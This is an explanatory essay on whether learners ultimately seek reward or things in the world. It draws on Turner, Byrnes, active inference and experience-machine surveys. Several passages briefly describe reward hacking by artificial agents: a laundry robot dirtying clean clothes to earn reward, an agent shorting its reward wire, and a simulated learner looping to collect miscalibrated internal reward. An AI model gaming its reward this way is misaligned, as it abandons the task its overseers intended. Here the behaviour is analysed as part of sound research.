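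A simple learning rule shows how little a learner needs to know about reward. Suppose a learner chooses between pizza and salad, and a number h sets how strongly it leans towards pizza. The probability of choosing pizza is p = 1/(1 + e^(−h)). When the learner chooses pizza and receives a reward r, a rule called REINFORCE changes h as follows:

h becomes h + αr(1 − p)

If h starts at 0, the learner is undecided and p is 0.5. With α and r both equal to 1, one pizza raises h to 0.5 and p to 0.62, and a second raises p to 0.71. The reward only sets the size of each step. Unlike the rule that updated the coffee-maker's values, this one doesn't require the learner to predict reward.

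The rule isn't stated in terms of thoughts either. Turner originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, but corrected this in November 2022. In methods like REINFORCE, reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, but it doesn't necessarily strengthen the thoughts that led to them. The pizza story is therefore a plausible picture of how people learn, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics.

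One objection is that training selects for learners that get a lot of reward, so it should produce learners that want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for creatures that spread their genes, yet hardly anyone makes that their goal. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes along with reward. If the target in a maze is the only red object there, training favours learners that head for red objects as much as it favours learners that seek reward. This reply shows that training doesn't guarantee a desire for reward, but not that such a desire is unlikely.

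Some theorems guarantee that a learner will eventually make the choices that bring the most reward. Turner cites value iteration, a method that passes the value of each state back to the states that lead to it. If cocaine on the other side of the world would bring a huge reward, its value spreads back step by step until the learner leaves home to get it. But this works only if the method covers every possibility. A creature that tried every action once would soon die, and people can go their whole lives without trying cocaine.

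Turner accepts that people sometimes want reward. Turner thinks most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they badly needed the food. This preference is compatible with the world-directed view and conflicts only with the idea that people never care about their own experience.

### A planner and a drug

In 2023 Turner limited the argument to methods like REINFORCE, in which the learner doesn't need to predict where its actions will lead. People often do make such predictions, especially when a decision matters. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who models human motivation, has a version of the argument for learners that plan.

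In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes compares a learner trained by reward to an agent with desires and a little demon that edits them. The agent picks the plan it finds most desirable. The demon knows nothing about the world, but it can see the reward. If the agent gave an outcome 10 points of desire and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon lowers the desire for whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. Together they tend to collect reward, but only the agent makes plans, and it plans for what it currently desires.

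Byrnes similarly divides the brain into a part that learns and a mostly hardwired part that sets the learning part's goals and rewards. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses this division. Byrnes doesn't extend the model to today's language models. According to *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (Byrnes, 2026), they mostly don't choose their actions by reinforcement learning and search.

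Byrnes (2025) explains in *Reward button alignment* that a planner chooses using its current value function, which changes only after the planner has acted. Suppose an agent can either drive out to fetch a stranded friend or stay home and take a drug. It values "friend safe" at 8 and "drug taken" at −5. It has read about the drug and knows that taking it would produce a reward of 100, while fetching the friend would produce a reward of 8. Neither choice has important later consequences, so the agent can't be trying to avoid a hangover or years of misery.

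An agent that scored the plans by the reward it expected would give 8 to fetching the friend and 100 to taking the drug, so it would take the drug. Byrnes's planner scores them by its current values. It still gives 8 to fetching the friend but gives −5 to taking the drug, so it fetches the friend.

Now suppose that someone slips the agent a dose. The reward prediction error is 100 − (−5) = 105. With a learning rate of 0.5 and no later states to count, the new value of "drug taken" is:

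−5 + 0.5 × 105 = 47.5

The next evening the agent compares 8 with 47.5, so it now wants the drug. A second dose would raise the drug's value to 73.75, and further doses would bring it ever closer to 100.

So a person whose every desire was shaped by reward could know exactly how rewarding a drug is and still not want it, if they judge it by desires that the drug hasn't yet changed. They could refuse it without doubting its effects or fearing the consequences. Byrnes points out that people become addicted to drugs by trying them, not by learning that they exist. The example also distinguishes C from A. Past reward formed this person's desires, but an agent that aimed at its own future reward would have sought out the drug.

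Even after the dose, the agent still doesn't aim at reward in general. If it read about a different drug with a reward of 200 and valued that drug at −5, it wouldn't take it, although a drug similar to the first might have some of the same appeal. It also still values "friend safe" at 8. An addict who neglects a friend may care about the friend as much as before, but want the drug more. Many addicts also wish they didn't want the drug. When a commenter raised this, Byrnes attributed it to the many other drives and preferences that compete with the desire for the drug.

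One dose has such a large effect because the learning rate is high. At a rate of 0.01, the first dose would raise the drug's value only to −3.95, and the drug's value would overtake the friend's after 14 doses. Experiments are needed to find out how readily real drugs win out over other rewards.

### Do people pursue reward badly?

Seth Herd, who has published on the neuroscience of human decision-making, argues that people aim at reward but aren't very good at it. When they face an important decision, they imagine a few striking outcomes, get a sense of how rewarding each would be, and roughly average the results. Someone considering the experience machine may picture the suffering of the family they would leave behind, which seems so bad that it outweighs a lifetime of pleasure. Herd concludes that people who reason better will pursue reward more strictly, and that the same goes for machines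 that plan well.

If Herd is right, the agent in the drug example made a mistake. Its value of −5 was supposed to estimate reward, and it knew that the reward would be 100. A better reasoner would have corrected the estimate without having to take the drug.

Byrnes's model leaves some room for such a correction. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* allows that an agent may find a conflict between its value function and its learned predictions of reward, and remove it just by thinking. The agent will therefore refuse the drug only if it knows about the reward of 100 in the way it might know the drug's price, as a fact that doesn't make it want the drug. People's knowledge of reward often seems to be like this. Someone who has never smoked can explain how nicotine acts on the brain without wanting a cigarette. But people can also come to want a dish from a friend's description, so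 knowledge sometimes changes desire before any reward arrives.

Herd's explanation of the experience machine faces a difficulty, because once inside you would know nothing of your family's suffering, so it would not reduce your reward. If you refuse because you mistakenly counted their suffering as a future loss of your own, you should change your mind once someone points out the mistake. If you understand the point and still refuse, you are giving weight to the suffering itself. You may well feel distress as you imagine it, but acting on that present distress is a case of B, not A. Surveys can help show whether people refuse for this reason.

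Another participant in the discussion objected that many clever people choose the things they hold dear over reward. Even if intelligence and hedonism were weakly linked, that wouldn't show that everyone is aiming at reward. If clever people were slightly more likely to prefer classical music to K-pop, that wouldn't mean K-pop fans were making a mistake. The same participant noted that a consistent hedonist has to give up pleasure now for the sake of pleasure decades away, which can feel like living for someone else. Anyone who can do that can commit to a plan that isn't about their present feelings, and could use the same ability to pursue goals other than pleasure.

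Herd offers the argument as theory and isn't sure how anyone could test whether people aim at reward. As with the paradox of hedonism, people's failure to get the most reward is only weak evidence that they aren't trying to get it.

### The button and the wire

Even a learner that starts out caring about things in the world might come to care about reward as it learns more. In 2025 a commenter raised this worry with Byrnes using one of Byrnes's own examples, an agent that gets a reward whenever someone presses a red button on the wall. A very simple agent would enjoy videos of the button, since they look the same as the real button. A cleverer agent would care about the actual button. An agent slightly cleverer than that would realise that the button works through a wire behind the wall, and its attention would shift to the wire and then to the reward itself.

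Byrnes replied that understanding the wire isn't enough to make the agent want to tamper with it. The agent could wire up a drawer full of similar buttons for its own projects and still want only this button pressed. Cutting into the wall would seem like a terrible plan to the agent, because it would destroy what the agent cares about most and make the agent stop caring about it. Videos of the button would soon lose their appeal, because no reward follows them. Byrnes added that people can be quite intelligent and still not want to take highly addictive drugs.

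Reward prediction error helps explain why the agent's attention needn't shift. Suppose the agent values a press of the button at 10, and each press brings a reward of 10. The error is zero, so the agent has nothing more to learn from the reward, and finding out about the wire doesn't make the wire any more desirable. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers" and gives the example of a child who learns to love sweets and later finds out that they cause certain brain signals. The thought of sweets already predicts the reward, so the adult doesn't begin to crave the signals. But an agent that did short the wire would get 10 from something it had valued at 0, and would soon want to do it again. Byrnes agrees that wireheading is a trap for anyone who tries it.

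This protection is incomplete, because someone who is thinking about the reward signal when an unexpected reward arrives may come to want the signal too. Byrnes therefore distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, a wish for more reward when other things are equal, from a strong one, in which only reward matters. Byrnes thinks almost everyone has something like the weak drive but almost nobody has the strong one. The version of A about the reward signal would require everyone to have the strong drive.

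The commenter thought that people care about reality because of evolution rather than learning within a lifetime, because someone who learned only by trial and error could hardly survive in a world where mistakes are often fatal. Byrnes answered that evolution often works through reward. People can't learn from a fatal fall, but an inborn fear of heights acts as a punishment for going near a cliff edge, and it teaches them to keep away from heights in many new situations. On either account, people can end up caring about things other than reward.

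Leo Gao, another AI safety researcher, questions whether "caring about reward" describes a single goal. In a machine, sensors feed a program that calculates the reward and stores the result as a number in memory. Such a learner might care about the program producing a high number, about the memory holding one, or about a particular transistor misfiring. Each of these is a physical fact about the world, like rubbish being in a bin. A learner could even care about the number in memory after someone had disconnected that number from the learning process and it no longer served as a reward.

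The same problem arises in the brain. Someone who wanted reward as such might want certain neurons to release dopamine, or the connections between neurons to change, and one could happen without the other. So a learner would have to come to care about one of these events, just as it might come to care about pizza or a friend's safety, rather than automatically wanting reward before anything else. Gao's point doesn't refute A, since people might still turn out to want some particular event in their own brains. It is also weaker against the version of A about felt pleasure, which people can recognise and want without knowing how the brain produces it.

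Gao doesn't think this makes wireheading unlikely. A learner could tamper with its reward without having reward as its goal, and a powerful learning process would tend to favour tampering because it brings so much reward. Another researcher replied that a learning process can strengthen only what the learner does, which depends on what the learner already wants. Gao answered that reward circuitry capable of some planning could gradually steer a person towards addictive things before the person recognised them as addictive. Human reward circuitry seems much simpler than that. It can't respond to an electrode until someone has switched the electrode on, so people who foresee the danger have time to stay away.

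### Rewards for other people's happiness

If people come to want the things that led to reward, they can learn to want a friend's happiness only if it leads to reward. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) proposes two inborn sources of such reward. Sympathy Reward is positive when a friend or someone you admire seems happy, and negative when they seem to be suffering. Approval Reward is positive when such a person seems to think well of you, and negative when they seem to think badly of you. With enemies, the signs flip, so their suffering becomes rewarding. Byrnes attributes all of this to a single hypothesized circuit deep in the brain, which nobody has yet identified.

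For sympathy to work at a distance, thoughts must be able to trigger reward. Byrnes asks us to suppose that seeing a big spider were unpleasant but knowing that one was nearby were not. You would soon learn to solve the problem by closing your eyes. Byrnes suggests that the inborn reaction to seeing a spider spreads to the belief that a spider is there, so closing your eyes doesn't help. In the same way, the news that a friend abroad has recovered from an illness can be rewarding even though you don't see or hear the friend.

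Byrnes defines a desire as a learned concept that was active just before a reward and that now seems good as an end in itself. On this account, reward can produce an ultimate desire for a friend's happiness. But the desire lasts only as long as it keeps predicting reward, so a person would eventually stop wanting the friend's happiness if it never triggered reward again. Byrnes's view resembles Garson's reinforcement hedonism in this respect.

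Sympathy Reward also gives people a reason to look away from suffering. If a friend's pain is unpleasant for you, you can relieve your own discomfort by helping, but you can also think about something else or persuade yourself that the friend is fine. You might even come to see the friend as an enemy, or as hardly a person. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people don't always look away. Anxiety may keep drawing their attention back to the friend, and love may also play a part, as may the pleasure of imagining that others admire their compassion. If people wanted only to feel better, they would look away whenever that was easier than helping, so those who keep paying attention are harder for A to explain.

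Byrnes observes that sympathy gives people some motivation to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink, or to put the friend in an experience machine against their wishes. Approval Reward discourages this, because most people would be ashamed to treat a friend that way. Someone moved only by sympathy would care about another person's feelings but not about what that person wanted, so even concern for others can be concern about pleasure. It would still count against the view that people value only the reward they expect, since the pleasure is someone else's.

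If people have Approval Reward, they may be kind only to win admiration. Suppose you have good news for your friend Zoe. You might look forward to telling her because she will be happy, or because she will like you more for it. Byrnes thinks people in this position are usually thinking about Zoe's happiness when the reward arrives, so they come to want her happiness. Byrnes regards the difference between the two motives as minor, since people would behave much the same either way. But if you want to be liked, Zoe's happiness is only a means to that. To tell the motives apart, an experimenter would have to find a case in which telling her the news wouldn't improve her opinion of you.

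*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) presents a debate between a pessimist and an optimist about whether people would stay kind and honest if they had no chance of getting caught. The pessimist points out that Byrnes, when tempted to lie, often imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. Without that risk, there might be nothing to stop the lie. The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character. They can't be plotting to win the cartoon character's favour, since it doesn't exist. The pessimist answers that people with unchecked power over others often start behaving badly.

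Byrnes went back and forth on this question for a long time. Someone who tries to live up to the standards of a cartoon hero is a good counterexample to the idea that decent people always seek someone's actual approval, since the hero is imaginary. The example is weaker against hedonism, because living up to those standards feels good, and a hedonist can say that people do it for the feeling.

### Empathy as a side effect of learning

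Millidge (2023) argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* that people may not need a special circuit to start caring about others. Nobody can try every situation, so the brain has to estimate how rewarding a new one would be from its resemblance to familiar ones. My sister's pain resembles my own, and my brain probably represents the two in similar ways. Having learned that my own pain is bad, it could then rate hers as bad too. That would be a wrong prediction of my own reward, since her pain doesn't hurt me, but it would make me want her to be free of pain.

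This theory implies that people should empathise most with those most like them, and that other mammals should feel empathy too. Millidge reports that people empathise more with species more closely related to humans. Rats also refuse to pull a lever for food if it gives another rat a painful shock. These findings fit the theory, but they would also fit an evolved circuit that responds to similarity.

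Byrnes objects that learning should quickly remove the mistake. Suppose that eating chocolate gives me a reward of 10, and that I therefore come to value your eating chocolate at 4. I watch you eat some and get no reward. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value falls to 2, and after I watch twice more it is 0.5. *Against empathy-by-default* (Byrnes, 2024) makes the same point with tofu and feta. A child who loves tofu might expect to like feta because it looks similar, but the first bite shows whether they do, and adults have separate opinions of the two. Babies may likewise enjoy seeing someone else get a hug because they enjoy hugs themselves, but Byrnes doesn't expect this confusion to last.

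Millidge replied that people do become less sensitive to suffering when they see a lot of it. He suggested that where empathy lasts, the brain may turn the spillover into actual reward or punishment, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. Millidge concedes much of Byrnes's objection here, because this mechanism is like the one Byrnes proposes. Spillover could still explain how concern begins, but something else has to sustain it.

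Another commenter suggested that ordinary life might sustain it, since being nice to people is rewarded almost everywhere. Byrnes was sceptical because people readily drop childhood lessons that no longer apply. They grow up knowing that they mustn't drive, then start driving without hesitation once they are old enough. Teenagers are also notorious for not caring much about their parents' well-being, even while they still depend on it.

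### A simulated caregiver

Children often go on behaving as their parents taught them when no parent is there to praise them. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) used computer simulations to study how this could happen. In the basic version, a learner moved around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles. It received a penalty of 0.045 for each step forward, and a simulated caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reached a green square. After 6,000 rounds, the simulation removed the caregiver. An ordinary reinforcement learner soon stopped reaching the square, because it was still penalized for moving and no longer received any reward for arriving.

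Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then gave the learner an internal model of the caregiver. While the caregiver was present, a separate network learned to predict how much reward the caregiver would give for each action in each situation. Once the caregiver had left, these predictions took the place of the missing reward. The total reward that trained the learner was:

U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

Rₑ is the reward from the environment, which here was only a penalty for moving. Rₛ is the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ is the internal reward. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards.

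The learner with the internal model kept reaching the green square as often as a learner whose caregiver had stayed. After training on grids with one obstacle, it could also keep learning on grids with five, using only the internal reward and the penalty for moving. On those grids, it did significantly better than a copy that had stopped learning when the caregiver left, and not significantly worse than a learner that still received the caregiver's reward.

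To study concern for others, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner had the caregiver reward the learner when a different player reached the green square. A boulder blocked that player's path, and only the learner could move it. The caregiver left after 2,400 rounds. The ordinary learner then stopped helping, but the learner with the internal model kept clearing the path, even on new grids. So reward from a caregiver can produce helping that continues long after the caregiver leaves, as we would expect from C.

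It is harder to say whether this learner wanted the other player to succeed or wanted the internal reward, because the two normally came together. They diverged in a separate test on the basic task, in which Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the internal model on only a twelfth of the usual data. The poorly trained model gave reward in the wrong places. Over time, the learner collected more internal reward but reached the green square less often, and it began to move in loops.

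The loops don't prove that the learner had wanted reward all along, because it was still learning from the internal reward. Each reward for looping made looping more likely, just as the dose made the agent want the drug. To find out what the learner wanted beforehand, an experimenter would have to offer it a choice between the square and the internal reward before it had ever been rewarded for looping. This learner couldn't have understood such an offer, because it acts on learned tendencies and doesn't imagine where its actions will lead.

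## The theory that people minimise prediction error instead of seeking reward

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, and colleagues have tried to explain behaviour without appealing to reward. According to their theory, active inference, the brain predicts its sensory input and acts to make those predictions come true. If that is all people do, they don't ultimately seek reward, and claim A is false. But the world-directed view wouldn't follow, because a good enough illusion could also make the predictions come true.

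### Desires as predictions

Someone whose prediction is wrong can change the prediction, as when they expect sunshine and feel rain, or act to make it true, as when they expect to be warm, feel cold and put on a coat. On this theory, a desire is a prediction that a person acts to fulfil. For example, *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) proposes that people are born expecting a body temperature of about 37°C and that experience can't revise this expectation, so a cold person has to act until it comes true.

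In this theory, "surprise" means how improbable an input is according to the brain's model of the world, not the feeling of being surprised. It equals −ln p, where p is the input's probability. An input with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.1 has a surprise of 2.3. Surprise is often too hard to calculate, so the theory proposes that the brain instead minimises free energy, which is never lower than surprise. Neither quantity involves the reward prediction error.

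Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, distinguish two versions of the theory. In the older one, a mother who wants her crying baby to be calm predicts that the baby is calm and soothes it to remove the error. In the newer one, which they trace to a 2015 paper by Friston and others, she can believe the baby is crying while preferring it to be calm. She then compares her possible actions by their expected free energy.

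### Scoring two options

The expected free energy of an action, G, is the sum of its risk and its ambiguity. Risk is the gap between the outcomes a person expects and the outcomes they prefer. The theory writes preferences as probabilities, so if Q(o) is the expected probability of an outcome and P(o) is its preferred probability, then:

risk = the sum over all outcomes of Q(o) × ln[Q(o)/P(o)]

Ambiguity is how unpredictable the observations would be even to someone who knew the true state of the world.

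Suppose that Ana is in bed and thinks her baby, in the next room, is equally likely to be calm or crying. Her preferences give a probability of 0.9 to hearing calm breathing and 0.1 to hearing crying. If she goes in, she has a 70% chance of settling the baby, and she will hear clearly whether it worked. The ambiguity is therefore zero, and the risk is:

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) = 0.15

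Her other option is to stay in bed and listen through a crackly monitor, which makes a calm baby sound upset, or an upset baby sound calm, one time in five. She then expects to hear calm breathing half the time, so the risk is 0.51. The crackle adds an ambiguity of 0.50, which brings the total to 1.01. Going in has a lower score, which makes it the better option. If Ana chooses each option with probability proportional to e^(−G), she goes in about 70% of the time.

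### Preferring a sound or preferring a calm baby

Ana's preferences are about what she hears. This is the standard form of the theory. *Scaling active inference* (2019), for example, describes goals as preferences for favourable observations. But *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) notes that it is sometimes convenient to define preferences over hidden states of the environment instead. Suppose another mother, Beth, is in the same situation, but her preferences are about whether her baby *is* calm (0.9) or crying (0.1).

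Now give both mothers a third option. They can play a recording of calm breathing that drowns out any crying but does nothing for the baby. The scores are then:

| Option | Ana (prefers calm sounds) | Beth (prefers a calm baby) |
|---|---|---|
| Go in | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Play the recording | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Listen through the monitor | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Ana's best option is the recording, even though she knows it is a recording, while Beth's is to go in. Ana would also go in if that had a 90% chance of settling the baby, but she only ever goes in for the sake of the sound.

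If a babysitter secretly plays the recording, both mothers believe that the baby is calm and stay in bed. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri point out in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) that risk compares an agent's preferences with its beliefs, so minimising risk achieves the agent's goal only if the beliefs are accurate. If the mothers discover the trick, Beth has a reason to get up, but Ana doesn't as long as the recording keeps playing. Beth is like Soares's stamp collector, which used an estimate of its stamps to get more stamps.

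Da Costa and colleagues treat the two forms as roughly interchangeable. They replace preferences over states with preferences over outcomes by assuming that the agent's beliefs after an observation would be close to those its preferred model would give. This assumption is reasonable when sounds are a good guide to the baby's state, but it fails for the recording. After hearing the recording, Beth still thinks there is only a 50% chance that her baby is calm, far from the 90% she prefers.

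Oddly, even Beth ranks the recording above the crackly monitor in the table, although only the monitor could tell her anything about the baby. The theory gives this result because ambiguity measures how unpredictable the sounds are, and a recording is perfectly predictable.

Neither mother fits claim A, because neither is trying to get pleasure or a reward signal. But only Beth fits the world-directed view, since everything Ana wants lies within her own experience. The theory also allows for people who do fit A. Torresan and colleagues report that researchers who test active inference programs on reinforcement-learning tasks commonly make the reward signal itself the preferred observation. Active inference therefore doesn't settle what people ultimately want, because it allows for all three kinds of preference.

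### The dark room

If people minimise surprise, it is unclear why they don't shut themselves in a dark, quiet room where nothing unexpected happens. A review of the book *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argues that because such a life has limited appeal, perception and action must have some purpose beyond minimising surprise.

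*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives the usual reply, that surprise depends on the creature's model. Evolution has given people models in which hunger and thirst are improbable, so someone starving in a dark room would be in a very surprising state, even with little to see. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat, unlike a human, might expect to spend long periods in the dark.

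This answers the objection only because the creature prefers some states to others. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) treats having no preference about something as "liking whatever we predict will happen", so a creature with no preferences would have no reason to leave the room. The problem can also arise in practice. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an artificial agent that was given a preference for predictable events. The usual rule for choosing actions would have led it to seek the equivalent of a dark room, so its designers changed the rule to favour actions that would improve the agent's model.

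Theories based on reward face a problem similar to the dark room. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes a laundry robot that gets reward for cleaning clothes and starts to dirty clean ones so that it can wash them again. A creature that sought only reward would also have every reason to wirehead, or trigger its reward signal directly. Under either kind of theory, whether a creature behaves this way depends on what it wants, so the dark room is no reason to prefer a reward-based theory to active inference.

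### Can predictions explain motivation?

The philosopher Colin Klein (2018) argues in *What do predictive coders want?* that prediction alone can't explain why people act. He finds that attempts to solve the dark-room problem within predictive models of the brain either fit the evidence badly or require impossible amounts of computation. Friston's general principle might escape the problem, but only as a highly idealised model that isn't literally true of real creatures.

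Klein made a further argument in 2020, which Junker and colleagues illustrate with a woman who drinks because she predicts, "When I am thirsty, I drink water." This prediction has to resist evidence, because if going without water for a while could make her revise it, it wouldn't get her to the tap. But when she learns that the water is contaminated, she must stop acting on the prediction at once. She could instead predict, "When I am thirsty, I drink water unless it is contaminated," but she would also need exceptions for poison, theft, religious fasts and countless other cases. Her behaviour is easy to explain if she has desires as well as beliefs, because she can keep the same beliefs about thirst and now want bottled water instead.

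Andy Clark, a philosopher who defends the predictive approach, replied that desires are predictions about what we would observe if we acted, and that how strongly each one moves us depends on how much weight the brain gives it. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) discusses a similar reply, in which the brain gives some predictions priority over others. These replies can account for the contaminated water example, since the brain could give less weight to the prediction about drinking from the tap. But the weight would have to fall because the water is harmful, not because the prediction has become less accurate, and a weight that depends on harm and benefit functions as a desire.

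Junker and colleagues conclude that the theory can't both do without desires and explain everything people do. The newer version explains more by adding separate preferences, which bring desires back. That is a setback for anyone who hoped to reduce the whole mind to prediction, but it doesn't count against the world-directed view, which describes desires like Beth's for a calm baby.

### Reward under another name

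Some critics suspect that active inference merely relabels reward as a prior belief. One is certainly easy to convert into the other. The logarithms of Ana's two preferences, 0.9 and 0.1, differ by 2.2, so we could say that calm breathing is worth 2.2 more units of reward to her than crying. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) describes such a conversion, which has let researchers reuse reward functions from reinforcement learning. Da Costa and colleagues also show that expected free energy reduces to expected utility, the quantity people maximise in standard economics, when the terms for uncertainty are removed.

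The criticism is therefore largely fair for the part of the theory that deals with preferences, but the theory also adds a specific account of how people value information and variety. *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization* describes it as an extension of utility maximisation rather than its opposite.

But even a complete relabelling wouldn't support A. The 2.2 units measure how much more Ana wants one sound than the other. They aren't a feeling or a brain signal that she is trying to get, and we could convert Beth's preference for a calm baby into units of reward in the same way.

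### Experiments that compare the theories

No experiment on people's choices could refute active inference as a whole. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* that some set of prior beliefs can always make a person's choices look ideal. Specific models are easier to test. *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (2025) applied three of them to choices simulated by a simple reinforcement learner, and all three fitted badly.

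*Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2015) tested a prediction about variety. If you like two snacks equally, your preferences give each a probability of 0.5. A guarantee of one snack then has a risk of ln 2, or 0.69, while an even chance of either matches your preferences exactly and has a risk of zero. Active inference therefore predicts that you'll choose the lottery, although both options have the same expected utility. Twenty hungry people chose between lotteries containing different numbers of snacks. Where active inference predicted a clear preference that expected utility didn't, 75% of choices agreed with active inference. Another 19 people preferred options with more colours, even though the only prize was seeing one of the colours on a screen.

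The rival model allowed for people who like or dislike risk, but not for people who enjoy variety or suspense. Someone who enjoyed not knowing which snack was coming would make the same choices for pleasure.

Later studies tested whether people seek information. *Active inference and the two-step task* (Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg, 2022) reanalysed four sets of data on a game with two stages. An initial choice usually leads to one of two further choices, whose chances of reward change gradually. Active inference described people's choices better than a standard reinforcement-learning model in groups of 24 and 21 people, and about equally well in groups of 197 and 36. Roughly half of all participants seemed to value information. But the two models also differed in how they learned, so the better fit may be weak evidence of what people were seeking. *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task*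 (Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues, 2025) added reaction times for 23 people from the group of 24. Active inference again did better overall, but it couldn't explain how long people took to make their first choice.

Zhang and colleagues designed a game to separate different kinds of uncertainty, and recorded brain activity as 25 people played 120 rounds. Players gathered apples, which they could later exchange for money. One path always gave six apples. The other gave between none and twelve, with larger amounts more likely in some rounds than in others. Players could give a ranger one apple to find out which kind of round it was, and they usually did when they had the chance. Active inference fitted their choices better than two basic reinforcement-learning models.

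But paying the ranger doesn't show that people value information for its own sake. The risky path averaged 9.6 apples in generous rounds and 2.4 in stingy ones. A player who knew this could ask, take the better path, and average 6.8 apples after paying, compared with 6 for not asking. So someone who cared only about apples would ask too. The active inference model also had adjustable settings for how much each person valued information, and the reinforcement-learning models had none. A fairer comparison would include a reward-seeking model with a bonus for learning something new. In the brain recordings, activity towards the front of the brain tracked expected free energy, but it could do so whether players ultimately wanted apples, money or pleasure.

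One of the groups that Gijsen and colleagues reanalysed comes closer to showing what people ultimately want. People in this group tried to avoid electric shocks, sometimes to themselves and sometimes to an anonymous stranger. Both models treated "no shock" as the good outcome whoever was at risk, so they could describe how people learned to protect the stranger but not explain why they wanted to. To tell people like Ana from people like Beth, an experimenter would have to offer a choice between making the world better and only making it look better, and make sure that people knew which was which.

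## Surveys on the experience machine

*The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) poses the best-known choice between a real life and a more pleasant imitation. Scientists offer to put you in a tank and stimulate your brain so that you seem to be making a friend or writing a great novel. You pick two years' worth of experiences from a large library, then come out briefly to pick more. In the tank, you believe everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so you needn't stay out to look after them. In a 1989 version, you enter for the rest of your life and forget that you chose to.

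Nozick thought that we wouldn't use the machine, and concluded that "something matters to us in addition to experience". As an argument against claim A, that people ultimately aim only at their own future pleasure or reward, this becomes:

1. The machine would give a person more pleasure than their real life, and the person knows this.
2. Anyone who ultimately wanted only their own future pleasure would therefore enter.
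3. Most people would refuse.
4. So most people ultimately want something besides their own future pleasure.

Even one person who refused to enter the machine because they value the world itself would refute the claim that everyone values only the reward they expect. People who enter aren't evidence for that claim, because they may also want a real life but want the pleasure more.

Nozick suggested three reasons for refusing: we want to do things, not just feel as though we are doing them; we want to be a certain sort of person; and we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can make. All three are desires for something beyond experience, but the first two are about ourselves. Someone who refuses because she wants to be brave, not just to feel brave, is a counterexample to A but need not care about anyone else. Nozick's "result machine", which brings about in the world whatever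 you would have brought about yourself, could help to single out concern for others. A father who would enter the experience machine only if a result machine looked after his children must care what happens to them.

Philosophers have mostly used the case to argue that pleasure isn't the only thing that is good for a person. But what people want can differ from what is good for them. A mother might believe that the machine would be best for her and still refuse for her children's sake. Her refusal would count against A, but not against the theory that only pleasure is good for her. Some researchers asked participants what would be best for someone rather than what they would choose, so those answers bear less directly on A.

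### How many people would refuse?

The philosopher Frank Hindriks points out in the BBC's *'Experience machines'* (2024) that Nozick was only "sharing his own intuition". Later surveys mostly found that others shared this intuition. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave the 1974 version to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 66 (84%) preferred reality. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* reports that of 1,642 philosophers who answered a 2020 survey, 77% said they wouldn't enter and 13% said they would. In PhilPeople's *Editors' thoughts*, the survey's editors wonder whether they should have asked if entering is rational, but "would you enter?" is the better question for finding out what people want.

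Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with an experience pill that has similar effects but lets people stay in the world. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 29% of participants accepted the machine and 53% accepted the pill. Some people therefore seem to object more to leaving the world than to artificial pleasure. But a pill is also more familiar than a brain-stimulating machine, which may explain some of the difference. Hindriks and Douven also asked about a pill that makes people function better. Someone might want that pill for what they could then achieve or for the pleasure of achieving it, so their willingness to take it is weak evidence of whether they value the world itself or only the reward.

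Refusals were less common when Weijers (2018) surveyed 140 people in the United States online for *Experience Machine Experiments*. The machine on offer would make their experiences much more enjoyable and spare them any illness or disability. When asked what would be best for themselves, 42% said they should accept. Weijers found this share impressive, given that the scenario was basically Nozick's.

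### Choosing from inside the machine

If people refuse the machine because they value reality, those already inside one should want to leave. Felipe De Brigard tested this idea on undergraduates who had never studied philosophy, and published the results in 2010. They imagined a stranger coming to the door and telling them that their whole life had been a computer program. McConnell Center's *a response to experience machine* (2022) quotes the stranger's explanation: "You were not supposed to be connected; someone else was." The participants could return to their real life, or stay and have their memory of the conversation erased.

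Each group of about 24 students heard a different description of their real life. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the first three results below, and Weijers's paper gives the fourth.

| What students heard about real life | Chose to leave the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| It is nothing like the life they know | 41% |

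These groups are too small for fine comparisons. The difference between 54% and 50% is one student, and with 24 people, a result of 50% is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The 13% who chose prison were three students, who may have misread the question or picked that answer because it sounded heroic.

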